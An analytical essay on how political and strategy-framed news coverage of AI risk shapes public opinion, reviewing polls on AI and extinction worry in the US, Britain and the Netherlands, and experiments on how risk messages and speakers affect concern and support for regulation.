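Some scholars defend strategy coverage on the grounds that people like it. A close contest is exciting and easy to follow, so it may attract readers who would never open an article about testing standards, and some of them will learn about the issues along the way. Polls can also be useful. In a country with many parties, a voter may want to know which coalitions are possible.

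Zoizner's results count against the part of this argument that says strategy stories teach people about issues, because he found a negative effect on knowledge. *‘Horse race’ reporting of elections can harm voters, candidates, news outlets* (2019), from The Journalist's Resource, quotes him as finding that people consider such stories "less credible, interesting, and of low quality". That weakens the claim that the public enjoys them, although people do sometimes click on things they think are bad.

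But an experiment that assigns articles cannot show which ones people would have chosen. Suppose each reader learns three facts from an issue story about an AI bill and one from a strategy story. If 1,000 people read the issue story, 3,000 would have to read the strategy story to learn as many facts in total. Zoizner's figures compare what people know in each group, but they don't measure how many people would have read nothing.

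The Amsterdam experiments give the defenders some support. People who read any of the three reports put their chance of voting at 82.5 percent on average, against 75.5 percent for people who read nothing. Among the less knowledgeable, the figures were 78 and 65 percent. The strategy report did as well as the policy report. This contradicts what the Philadelphia experiment seemed to show, but it fits with Zoizner, who did not find lower participation. It does not show that people would have chosen to read the strategy report, and people who intend to vote don't always do so.

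Strategy coverage may also have a benefit that neither side of this argument considered. *Strategy News Is Good News* used a survey experiment and a separate analysis of survey data, and found that strategy coverage reduces people's hostility towards the party they oppose. Perhaps readers who see politics as a game everyone plays have less reason to single out the opposing party.

The defenders of strategy coverage are therefore right that it has not been shown to keep people away from politics. They have much less support for their claim that it teaches people about policy. To defend that claim, they would have to show that strategy coverage attracts enough extra readers to make up for how little each one learns.

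### How much of this applies to AI risk

The studies in Zoizner's meta-analysis date from 1997 to 2016, before advanced AI became a political subject, so applying their findings to AI risk requires inference. Some features of AI risk should make the effects of strategy coverage larger than average, while others should make them smaller or change how people act on their cynicism.

The main reason to expect a larger effect is that most readers know little about advanced AI and have no experience of the danger. Someone who has waited months for an operation knows from experience that hospitals have waiting lists, and a story about the health minister's ambitions would not make them doubt it. Nobody has lived through the loss of control of a highly capable AI system, so people have to rely on those who warn about it and those who dismiss the warnings. A story about the motives of either group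 can therefore affect whether people believe in the danger at all.

Knowing a lot about politics may not help readers much either, since someone can know every member of a Senate committee without knowing what alignment is. Some AI coverage, such as reports on how Kamala Harris and Downing Street handled the press around the Bletchley summit, also resembled the publicity stories that de Vreese and Elenbaas tested. If their finding holds for AI, these reports would have increased cynicism most among people who follow politics closely.

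The first story people see about a new subject may also have unusual influence. In an experiment on health care policy, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012, *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*) let participants choose their own information over time. Participants kept the opinions they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames. Someone who first heard of AI risk through a story about billionaires and "doomers" might therefore read a later explanation of alignment with suspicion, or skip it.

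Strategy coverage could have had almost no effect on what readers knew about alignment. In the experiments, people who read strategy stories learn less than others because the others get a better explanation. But several issue-framed reports on the Bletchley summit never mentioned alignment, so their readers got no explanation of it either. A gap like Zoizner's is plausible for knowledge of a particular law, though, because a story that set out what California's SB 1047 required of developers contained facts that a story about Governor Newsom's choices could leave out.

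The race metaphor probably causes less cynicism than stories about motives do. Aalberg and colleagues describe experiments in which polls and the language of war made readers think less about the issues but not more about strategy. A report that America is six months ahead of China might therefore distract readers from a safety bill without making them distrust its sponsor.

Weak party attachments on AI should also reduce the effect on people's policy preferences, because strategy stories about AI between 2022 and 2024 could seldom offer clear party cues. But voters with no party loyalty to protect have less reason to excuse a politician who is portrayed as acting selfishly, so these stories could make them more cynical without changing their opinion of a bill.

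Jackson's experiment shows that a strategy frame can lower support for a policy. Less engaged participants who read the strategy version supported joining the euro less than those who read the issue version. But the government would have to carry out that policy, and the strategy story gave people reasons to distrust politicians. Stories about AI often question companies' motives as well.

How cynicism affects readers' views on AI oversight depends on whom they become cynical about. Readers who conclude that AI companies will cut corners for profit may be more likely to support government testing of the companies' models, while those who conclude that ministers only want credit may have less trust in the bodies responsible for that testing. Someone could have both reactions to the same article and want strict rules from a government they don't trust.

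Research on news about online misinformation suggests that distrust of one institution can benefit another. Most of this news blames social media, according to *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*. In two experiments, people who saw such coverage trusted news on social media less and print news more. A story that blames AI companies could similarly make a public testing institute look more attractive. This is less likely if the story also raises suspicions about the people writing the rules, as Politico's report on AI fellows in Congress did.

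Even cynicism about companies alone could lead people to support or oppose regulation, depending on what the companies say they want. OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing system, so a reader who distrusted OpenAI could oppose licences as a way to shut out competitors. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the same reader could take that as a reason to support the bill. The reader could reach both positions without knowing what the rules would do.

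## Whether worry about AI rose and fell with the news

General concern about AI jumped in the United States in the first half of 2023 and has stayed near the new level since. Worry about human extinction, by contrast, fell during 2024 and recovered in 2025. The jump in general concern came before Politico's series on AI advisers and before the Bletchley summit, so the best-known strategy stories did not cause it. The actual cause is much harder to identify because ChatGPT, the first extinction warnings and a surge of news all arrived within a few months.

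### Two American trends

Most polls on AI measure opinion at a single point in time, and comparable long-run figures are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. Two organisations have repeated a relevant question often enough to show a trend. Pew Research Center (2026), a research institute in Washington, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. YouGov (2023), a polling company, first asked in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and repeated the question that November. The late 2024 result comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and the later ones from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

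| Date of poll | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Main events since the previous poll, to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | | |
| December 2022 | 38% | | Release of ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | | 46% | Pause letter, White House briefing |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | | Altman's Senate testimony, extinction statement |
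| November 2023 | | 43% | Politico's funding stories, Biden's order, Bletchley summit |
| August 2024 | 51% | | Politico's lobbying stories, debate over SB 1047 |
| November–December 2024 | | 36% | Veto of SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% | |
| March–April 2026 | | 45% | |
| June 2026 | 52% | | |

The margin of error was about four points in 2025 and 2026, so a change in the extinction column between two of those polls could be due to chance unless it exceeds about five and a half points. The drop from 43 to 36 percent and the later rise to 45 percent were both larger than that, but the overall rise from 43 to 45 was not.

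The figures in the other column come from larger samples. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a jump from 38 to 52 percent is far too big to be sampling error. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people normally do, so December 2022 is the safer baseline.

### What the dates rule out

The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between a Pew Research Center survey that ended on 18 December 2022 and the next, which began on 31 July 2023. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were mostly excited fell by five, so more of the increase probably came from people with mixed feelings than from people who had been mostly excited.

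Politico published its report on Sunak's advisers in mid-September 2023, and Bordelon's series, Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit came later. None of these can explain opinions that people had already given by early August.

Peter Doocy's questions at the White House, Altman's testimony and the statement on extinction all fell between the two surveys, as did most of ChatGPT's early growth. Roe and Perkins found that British headlines about AI also multiplied in the spring. With only one survey before these events and one after, nobody can tell how much of the 14-point change came from ChatGPT, the warnings or the reporting. A survey in mid-March, after many people had heard of ChatGPT but before the pause letter was published, would have been far more informative.

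In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, concern was only a point higher than in 2021. So the release did not immediately alarm the country, perhaps because most people had not heard of ChatGPT yet.

YouGov first asked its extinction question on 3 April 2023, four days after the White House briefing, so there is no earlier figure for measuring the effect of the first warnings. On 20 November, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, 43 percent of Americans were worried, slightly fewer than in April. If the summit's publicity frightened Americans, the effect was too small or too brief for this poll to detect.

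### The fall in extinction worry during 2024

Between November 2023 and December 2024, the share of Americans worried about extinction fell by seven percentage points. In those months, Bordelon described a culture clash between effective altruists and the rest of Washington, and reporters covered the fight over SB 1047. This part of the record best fits the idea that strategy stories made people doubt the danger.

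Other explanations are also possible. People had lived with chatbots for another year without a catastrophe, and they may have heard fewer warnings than in the spring of 2023. But it isn't clear that familiarity calms people. In a second poll from April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were worried about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them.

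Worry later rose again, which does not fit well with the theory that strategy stories caused the earlier fall. It was back at 43 percent by June 2025 and 45 percent the following spring, although reporters were by then tracing AI safety money into newsrooms as well as congressional offices. If suspicion of the donors had caused the fall, more stories about them should have slowed the recovery. But nobody measured how many of the people who became less worried in 2024, or more worried in 2025, had read any of these stories.

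### Britain before and during the summit

Britain has a baseline from before ChatGPT. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Five percent chose robots or AI in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022, and 17 percent in a 2023 survey published shortly after the statement on extinction. No other cause was chosen more often over those 15 months, and people were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetimes, so a general rise in pessimism cannot explain the increase. But both ChatGPT's release and the warnings fell within the 15 months, so the British figures also cannot be used to separate their effects.

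Two YouGov surveys help test whether the Bletchley summit changed British opinion. In May 2023, YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind when they thought about AI, and 17 percent chose its risks to humanity's survival. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, which YouGov published in the week of the summit, puts the figure at 18 percent. The share who thought first of everyday matters such as jobs went from 52 to 50 percent, and answers to the other questions had not changed either.

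These respondents probably answered before most reports on the summit's outcome appeared. But between May and the end of October they could have read about the extinction statement, Sunak's trip to Washington, the money behind their government's advisers and the preparations for Bletchley. Britons' first thoughts about AI did not change over that half-year, even though AI safety became a favourite subject of the prime minister.

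### Level on one measure, rising on others

The share of Americans who express general concern about AI has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since August 2023. This does not rule out an effect from political coverage, because few people may have read the stories, or some stories may have raised concern while others lowered it by about as much. A national average can also hide party differences, though Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found almost none on this question in 2025.

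The question itself may also be too blunt to register a change. It asks which of two feelings is stronger, so a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now gives the same answer both times. Questions that ask about consequences have picked up more movement:

- The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, according to YouGov, and was 46 percent in the spring of 2026.
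- In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) puts the increase at 11 points in a year.
- The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, in the same Pew Research Center surveys that found general concern unchanged.

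Opinion therefore kept growing more negative after 2023, mostly in 2025 and 2026, well after the political stories about Bletchley and SB 1047. These questions all concern everyday life and work, as did most AI news.

Worry about AI rose alongside the news in September 2026, the clearest such case since 2023. After a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov published a British survey titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported an American poll from 18 to 21 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll, also taken after warnings from industry figures, in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this.

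The timing makes it plausible that the warnings worried people, and most people could only have heard them through the media, so in that sense news coverage mattered. But the polls cannot separate the effect of a frightening statement from the effect of how reporters framed it, and they do not show whether a story about the speakers' motives would have worried readers less. YouGov also found, in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, that the growth in extinction worry since 2023 has been among liberals.

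### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI ranges from 16 to 73 percent across polls. YouGov (2025) asked Americans the British question, which has them choose up to three likely causes of extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a survey that asked about "a technology" without naming AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern about a potential threat to human survival, a milder phrase than the end of the human race.

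| What respondents said | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | August 2025 | 16% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | Early 2026 | 41% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | March–April 2026 | 45% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | About two-thirds |
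| They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

The dates explain some of the spread, because the two highest figures follow the warnings of September 2026, but they cannot explain most of it. In June 2025, 43 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, yet less than two months later only 16 percent put it among the three most likely causes of extinction. The contrast was similar in Britain, where only 17 percent chose AI from the list in 2023, but in another poll, of 1,287 adults, YouGov found that 75 percent were concerned that it could eventually threaten humanity.

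People who choose from a list of dangers have to weigh AI against the others. In 2025, 55 percent of the Americans who saw the list chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. Someone worried about all three and about AI had to leave one out. People who rate AI alone can express concern without ranking it against anything.

Concern is also different from a belief about likelihood. People can think extinction improbable and still be concerned about it, as they are about house fires. Some also think it likely without being concerned. In the second April 2023 poll, 62 percent of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it.

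Naming a cause in a poll question can raise the concern people report. Early in that poll, before any specific danger was mentioned, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46 percent were concerned about AI causing it and 66 percent about nuclear weapons causing it. It makes little sense to worry more about extinction by nuclear weapons than about extinction by any means, which includes nuclear weapons. People apparently worry more easily about something they can picture, and YouGov draws a similar lesson. If so, vivid news stories about a danger could also raise concern.

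People may also agree with whatever scenario a pollster puts to them. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults in which 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If a majority also thought AI would destroy humanity, at least a tenth of the sample must have accepted both. The two beliefs are compatible, since a system less intelligent than humans could start a nuclear war, but probably few respondents had this in mind.

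Critics thought the first extinction poll might have primed people to worry, because the preceding question quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". In a second poll of 1,000 people, taken from 7 to 11 April, YouGov moved the question about the pause later, dropped one about AI overtaking human intelligence, and listed AI alongside eight other dangers. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10 percent did. The share of worried respondents was again 46 percent, which suggests that the earlier question had not raised it. However, the letter was already in the news, so respondents may have seen its warning before taking the poll.

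Agenda-setting should change how important people think an issue is, which is different from how much they worry about it. Only 6 percent of the voters in the poll that Jain reported named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. People can care about AI and still put the cost of living and healthcare first, so Jain's headline goes too far in describing these voters as people who "don't care". Still, the 6 percent figure gives little sign that more than three years of heavy coverage had made AI a priority for voters.

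### Dutch readers and ChatGPT

*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study, is the strongest direct test of whether coverage changed its readers' minds. It surveyed the same people repeatedly during 2023 and compared their answers with what their usual news sources had published about ChatGPT.

The researchers collected 2,056 articles from 11 Dutch news organisations, published between January and October. Software translated each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT into English and classified it as positive, neutral or negative. The software's classifications agreed reasonably well with a human coder's on a test of 100 sentences. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. The researchers estimated how powerful the articles made ChatGPT seem by measuring how far each article's tone was from neutral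 in either direction, and by counting "strong" and "weak" words.

They then estimated what each person had probably seen. In an initial survey, respondents had reported how many days a week they used each outlet. The researchers multiplied that figure by the number of articles the outlet had published in the four weeks before an interview, then added up the results across outlets. Someone who read a newspaper five days a week would score 100 for it if it had published 20 articles about ChatGPT. To estimate exposure to a particular tone, the researchers also multiplied by the outlet's average tone, so an average of −0.1 would turn that 100 into −10.

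The sample came from a commercial panel of Dutch adults. The initial survey had 2,216 respondents, and four later waves asked about ChatGPT. The numbers below exclude careless respondents and people who had missed a required earlier wave. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT rated its effect on society.

| Interviews in 2023 | Respondents | Had heard of ChatGPT | Average rating, from 1 (will make society worse) to 7 (better) |
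|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 1,212 | 56% | 3.58 |
| March–April | 1,083 | 73% | 3.32 |
| July–August | 910 | 84% | 3.54 |
| September–October | 750 | 88% | 3.59 |

News exposure helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not heard of it by one survey wave, the statistical model predicted that 45 percent of people with low news exposure (one standard deviation below average) would learn of it by the next, against 54 percent of people with high exposure (one standard deviation above). The difference remained after Dubèl and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, television news, social media use, digital skills and general optimism about technology.

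Exposure to the coverage did not detectably change what people thought of ChatGPT. The researchers predicted each person's rating from their rating in the previous wave and the coverage they had probably seen since. Including the earlier rating matters because gloomy people may choose newspapers with gloomy coverage. The model used 1,916 ratings from 843 people and also allowed for differences in their usual level of optimism.

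An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to negative news was associated with a fall of 0.01 standard deviations in the rating (standard error 0.04), so the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.09 and a rise of 0.07 standard deviations. Even a fall of 0.09 would be little more than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Positive and neutral news had no clear effect either, and stories that made ChatGPT seem powerful did not persuade readers that it would affect society more.

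The average rating dipped in March and April, when the pause letter appeared, and then recovered. The letter may not have caused the dip, because people who had just heard of ChatGPT were joining the average at the time, and they may have been less favourable to begin with.

The absence of an effect could be due to the crude measure of exposure, which relies on people's memory of their usual habits and cannot show whether anyone read a given article. Errors of that sort tend to hide real effects, but the same measure did predict who learned about ChatGPT, so it could detect some effects. A bigger problem is that comparing readers of different outlets can miss the effect of a message that reached everyone. If such a message had turned the Dutch against ChatGPT, though, ratings should have been lower in the autumn than in January, and they were not.

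The coverage was also fairly calm. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell during the year, and the researchers found no sign of a moral panic, a burst of disproportionate public alarm, in either the press or the public. A campaign of frightening stories might have had a different effect. Respondents rated how a chatbot affected society, which could have made them think of cheating at school rather than advanced AI risk. The researchers searched only for articles that mentioned ChatGPT, so they missed other reports on extinction, and they did not code whether articles used a strategy frame. The study is good evidence that ordinary variation in the tone of AI news did not quickly change readers' views, but only indirect evidence about political stories on advanced AI risk.

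### American television viewers

An American survey seems to show the opposite. For *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,000 adults in August 2023 about the 2024 presidential election. About 83 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could spread misinformation during the election. People who followed AI news more often were more likely to be concerned, and so were the 51 percent who got AI news from television. Having used AI tools made no clear difference.

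The researchers' odds ratio of 1.47 for television represents a smaller difference in concern than readers might assume. If 80 percent of people who did not get AI news from television were concerned, about 85 percent of similar people who did would be concerned. The plausible range for the ratio runs from 1.03, which is almost no difference, to 2.11. Television was also the only one of the seven sources tested with a statistically significant result. If none of the seven were really connected with concern, there would still be roughly a 30 percent chance of at least one such result, assuming the tests were independent.

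A more basic weakness is that the researchers interviewed everyone only once, so they cannot tell whether television worried its viewers or worried people watched more news. Age is a further complication, because the television audience was older and the gap in concern was especially large among people over 65. Adjusting for age helps, but older viewers may also differ in what they watch and how much they trust technology. Yan and colleagues acknowledge most of this, but they write in one heading that AI news contributes to "rising concerns", although a single survey cannot show that concern was rising. They also did not measure what television was reporting. The Dutch researchers had repeated interviews and the articles themselves, so their null result deserves more weight than this correlation, even though it concerns a different country and a different worry.

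The two studies may not conflict. The American researchers counted people who answered "don't know" as unconcerned, and these made up more than two-fifths of the unconcerned group. Part of the difference between viewers and non-viewers could therefore be that viewers had heard of the problem and had an opinion about it. In that case, television made people aware of AI misinformation, just as Dutch newspapers made people aware of ChatGPT.

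## Experiments on how AI risk is presented

Experiments suggest that warnings of extinction from AI make people take that danger more seriously but do not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. Messages about AI's harms can raise support for regulation, though they tend to change beliefs more than they change that support. These experiments varied which risk a message stressed or who delivered it, and none appears to have compared a strategy frame with an issue frame.

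### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its editors thought that warnings of extinction drew attention away from the harms AI was already doing. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

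One reply came from Price (2024), a Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded a research centre on existential risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

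Price suggested commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude standard for AI. Even an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10,000 times that limit. People who want to dismiss the risk therefore need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it.

One objection is that a terrible enough imagined disaster could then justify banning almost anything. Price replied that experts' probability estimates for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That reply depends on how much one trusts the estimates, which rest on judgment because there have been no AI catastrophes to count.

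Price also warned against attacking the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless those motives bear on the credibility of their advice. Politico's reporting on who paid AI advisers would sometimes fall under that exception, for instance where a funder had an interest in the licensing rules an adviser recommended.

None of this settles whether talk of extinction takes attention away from other concerns. Price accepted that time and money are limited, and thought this was a reason to study immediate and long-term risks together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises, one of which is that talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws about future AI. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. However, that attention could have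 grown more without talk of extinction.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, later said he had been wrong. He separated the argument into a claim about individuals' opinions and a claim about the campaigners who influence policy, and thought events had supported neither. He said that since Biden's executive order, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

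### What extinction headlines did to readers' concerns

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such narratives distract individuals from those harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read about existential threats from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with short introductory texts, while the control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

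In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. They realised that people could read this question in more than one way, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average answers compared with the control group. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

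| Question | Study 1: 3,000 Americans, February 2024 | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, May 2024 | Study 3: 4,800 Americans, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

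The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7% of the scale's length in the first study. This is a small change, but participants had read only five headlines. The third study also asked about catastrophe, on a ten-point scale, and the rise of 0.31 was no longer statistically significant after the correction. In the first study, people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, whereas distraction would have made them think it less capable.

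Only the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms clearly points towards distraction. The result looks strong on its own, but Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in that study, enough for one or two to look significant by chance. After correction for this, the p-value was 0.051, which is too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to be a good reason to dismiss the result.

The better reason to doubt the finding is that the third study did not reproduce it. That study estimated a rise of 0.11, with a plausible range, inferred from the reported p-value, from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the two studies' estimates is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale.

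But the third study had no British participants, and everyone in it rated all the statements about present harms, whereas people in the second study rated one chosen at random. So the drop could still be real in Britain, or when people consider only one harm. A biased hiring program may seem less serious, even if no less likely, to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

In the third study, participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, because people would normally say that human extinction matters more than biased software. Some participants may have given lower ratings to outcomes they found far-fetched, although they were told to assume the outcome had happened. If so, the impact ratings, which were the only measure to show a drop in concern, are also the hardest to interpret.

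Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people who worry more about extinction worry less about everything else. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose among dangers that a participant could rate as all serious. The researchers also asked participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but the main article reports only the results for capability, likelihood and impact. It therefore does not show whether the people who became more worried about catastrophe also wanted governments to do more about it.

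### From belief to support for regulation

A May 2024 experiment funded by Georgia State University measured support for regulation. About 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then went straight to the questions, which used seven-point scales, while others first read an invented news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits or its dangers. The article on dangers covered jobs, health care, public safety, education and daily life.

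Readers of the article on dangers expected AI's effects to be 0.80 points worse than the control group did. They also rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important. The article on benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points but did not detectably reduce support for regulation.

An earlier experiment found much smaller effects from a single sentence warning that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 percent among people who saw the sentence and 58 percent among people who saw no message. Longer texts may be more persuasive, but the Georgia State articles combined several arguments, so we can't tell which one worked. A reader may have become more supportive of regulation because of the warnings about job losses alone.

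The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group read no article, so its impatient members stayed in, which could have distorted comparisons between that group and the article readers. The removals cannot easily explain the 1.2-point difference between readers of the two articles, because the same rule applied to both groups.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, the economists Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found a similar pattern for environmental harm. They gave each of 2,142 Americans either a short text on how AI could save energy, a text on how much energy it uses, or no text. People answered on scales from −100 to 100. The text on energy use lowered their opinion of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, but raised their support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only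 5 points, from an average of 42 in the control group. The researchers had predicted the direction of the 5-point change and used a one-sided test. Under the more common two-sided test, the change would be at the edge of statistical significance.

People may change their minds much more when someone explains the danger at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book event, where the audience heard a talk and then a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who had known less about the subject changed their views more. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

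There was no comparison group, so this was not an experiment. People who go to a talk on extinction are also unusual, and this audience's median estimate was already 50 percent before the talk. Still, the result shows that adults can change their views a lot in one evening, which five headlines would be unlikely to achieve.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

Strategy stories often give readers reasons to doubt the person giving a warning, so experiments that vary the speaker are especially relevant. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts to either a scientist or a journalist. This clearly changed only one of many answers, about whether people would prefer a refrigerator with AI. But participants had no reason to think that either speaker stood to gain. Readers who learn that a billionaire is paying an adviser do have a reason, and might react differently to the same words.

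Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed a study closer to the question of political coverage, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They analysed American news about AI and elites' cues to the public. Then, in a representative survey, they randomly varied a message's content and source and measured support for regulating AI.

The messages were about racial bias in automated decisions, job losses from automation, and the social effects of chatbots and similar systems. None was about extinction, so the experiment could show how sources affect support for AI regulation in general, but not whether they affect belief in loss of control. The abstract describes the design but gives no findings, and Mitts (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in July 2025.

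Polls that quote real people cannot separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the statement. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 60 percent of American voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo that developers must cultivate moral discernment, while 44 percent agreed with one by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against "the working man". The Pope's statement may simply be easier to agree with.

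The closest study to an experiment on politicisation is about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. They wrote three statements by an imaginary politician. In one, the politician said AI and automation would create jobs and promised to promote them. In another, the politician said they would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. The third combined the two. The control group read no statement.

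In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. The researchers then offered participants three real petitions on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced the share willing to sign one by about 3 points, from 45 percent. The pessimistic statement made no clear difference.

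Battiston and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise. Every statement came from a politician, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from hearing a politician and how much from what the politician promised. Someone told that the government will look after both innovation and workers may decide that a petition is unnecessary. The imaginary politician also had no opponent, and the statements described policies and their effects rather than anyone's tactics, so they had an issue frame by the definitions used for news stories.

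The fall in willingness to sign came mainly from people who had not expressed a clear view on AI and jobs earlier in the survey. Most people probably have even less settled views on AI alignment, so a politician's intervention could have a similar effect there, but the experiment did not test this.

### Which warnings people say would move them

Campaigners who want regulation have run their own tests to decide which risks to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out how to mobilise the public behind policies to reduce AI risks. The researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

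The study tested three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores, while inequality and mental health did worse. Extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

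The method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call everything important. But it only ranks messages against each other. Suppose that 40 percent of people would contact their representative without any message, 44 percent after one about extinction and 50 percent after one about jobs (the figures are invented). The extinction message would have increased contact, yet it could still rank last. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that saw no message, so their data don't support describing extinction messages as "ineffective".

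The result for weapons also complicates their advice to start with everyday harms. Weapons that could kill millions are a catastrophic risk too, and messages about them did better than messages about inequality. People can picture weapons and already know governments try to control them. The extinction messages may have been weak because they left the route to disaster vague, not because the disaster was too large.

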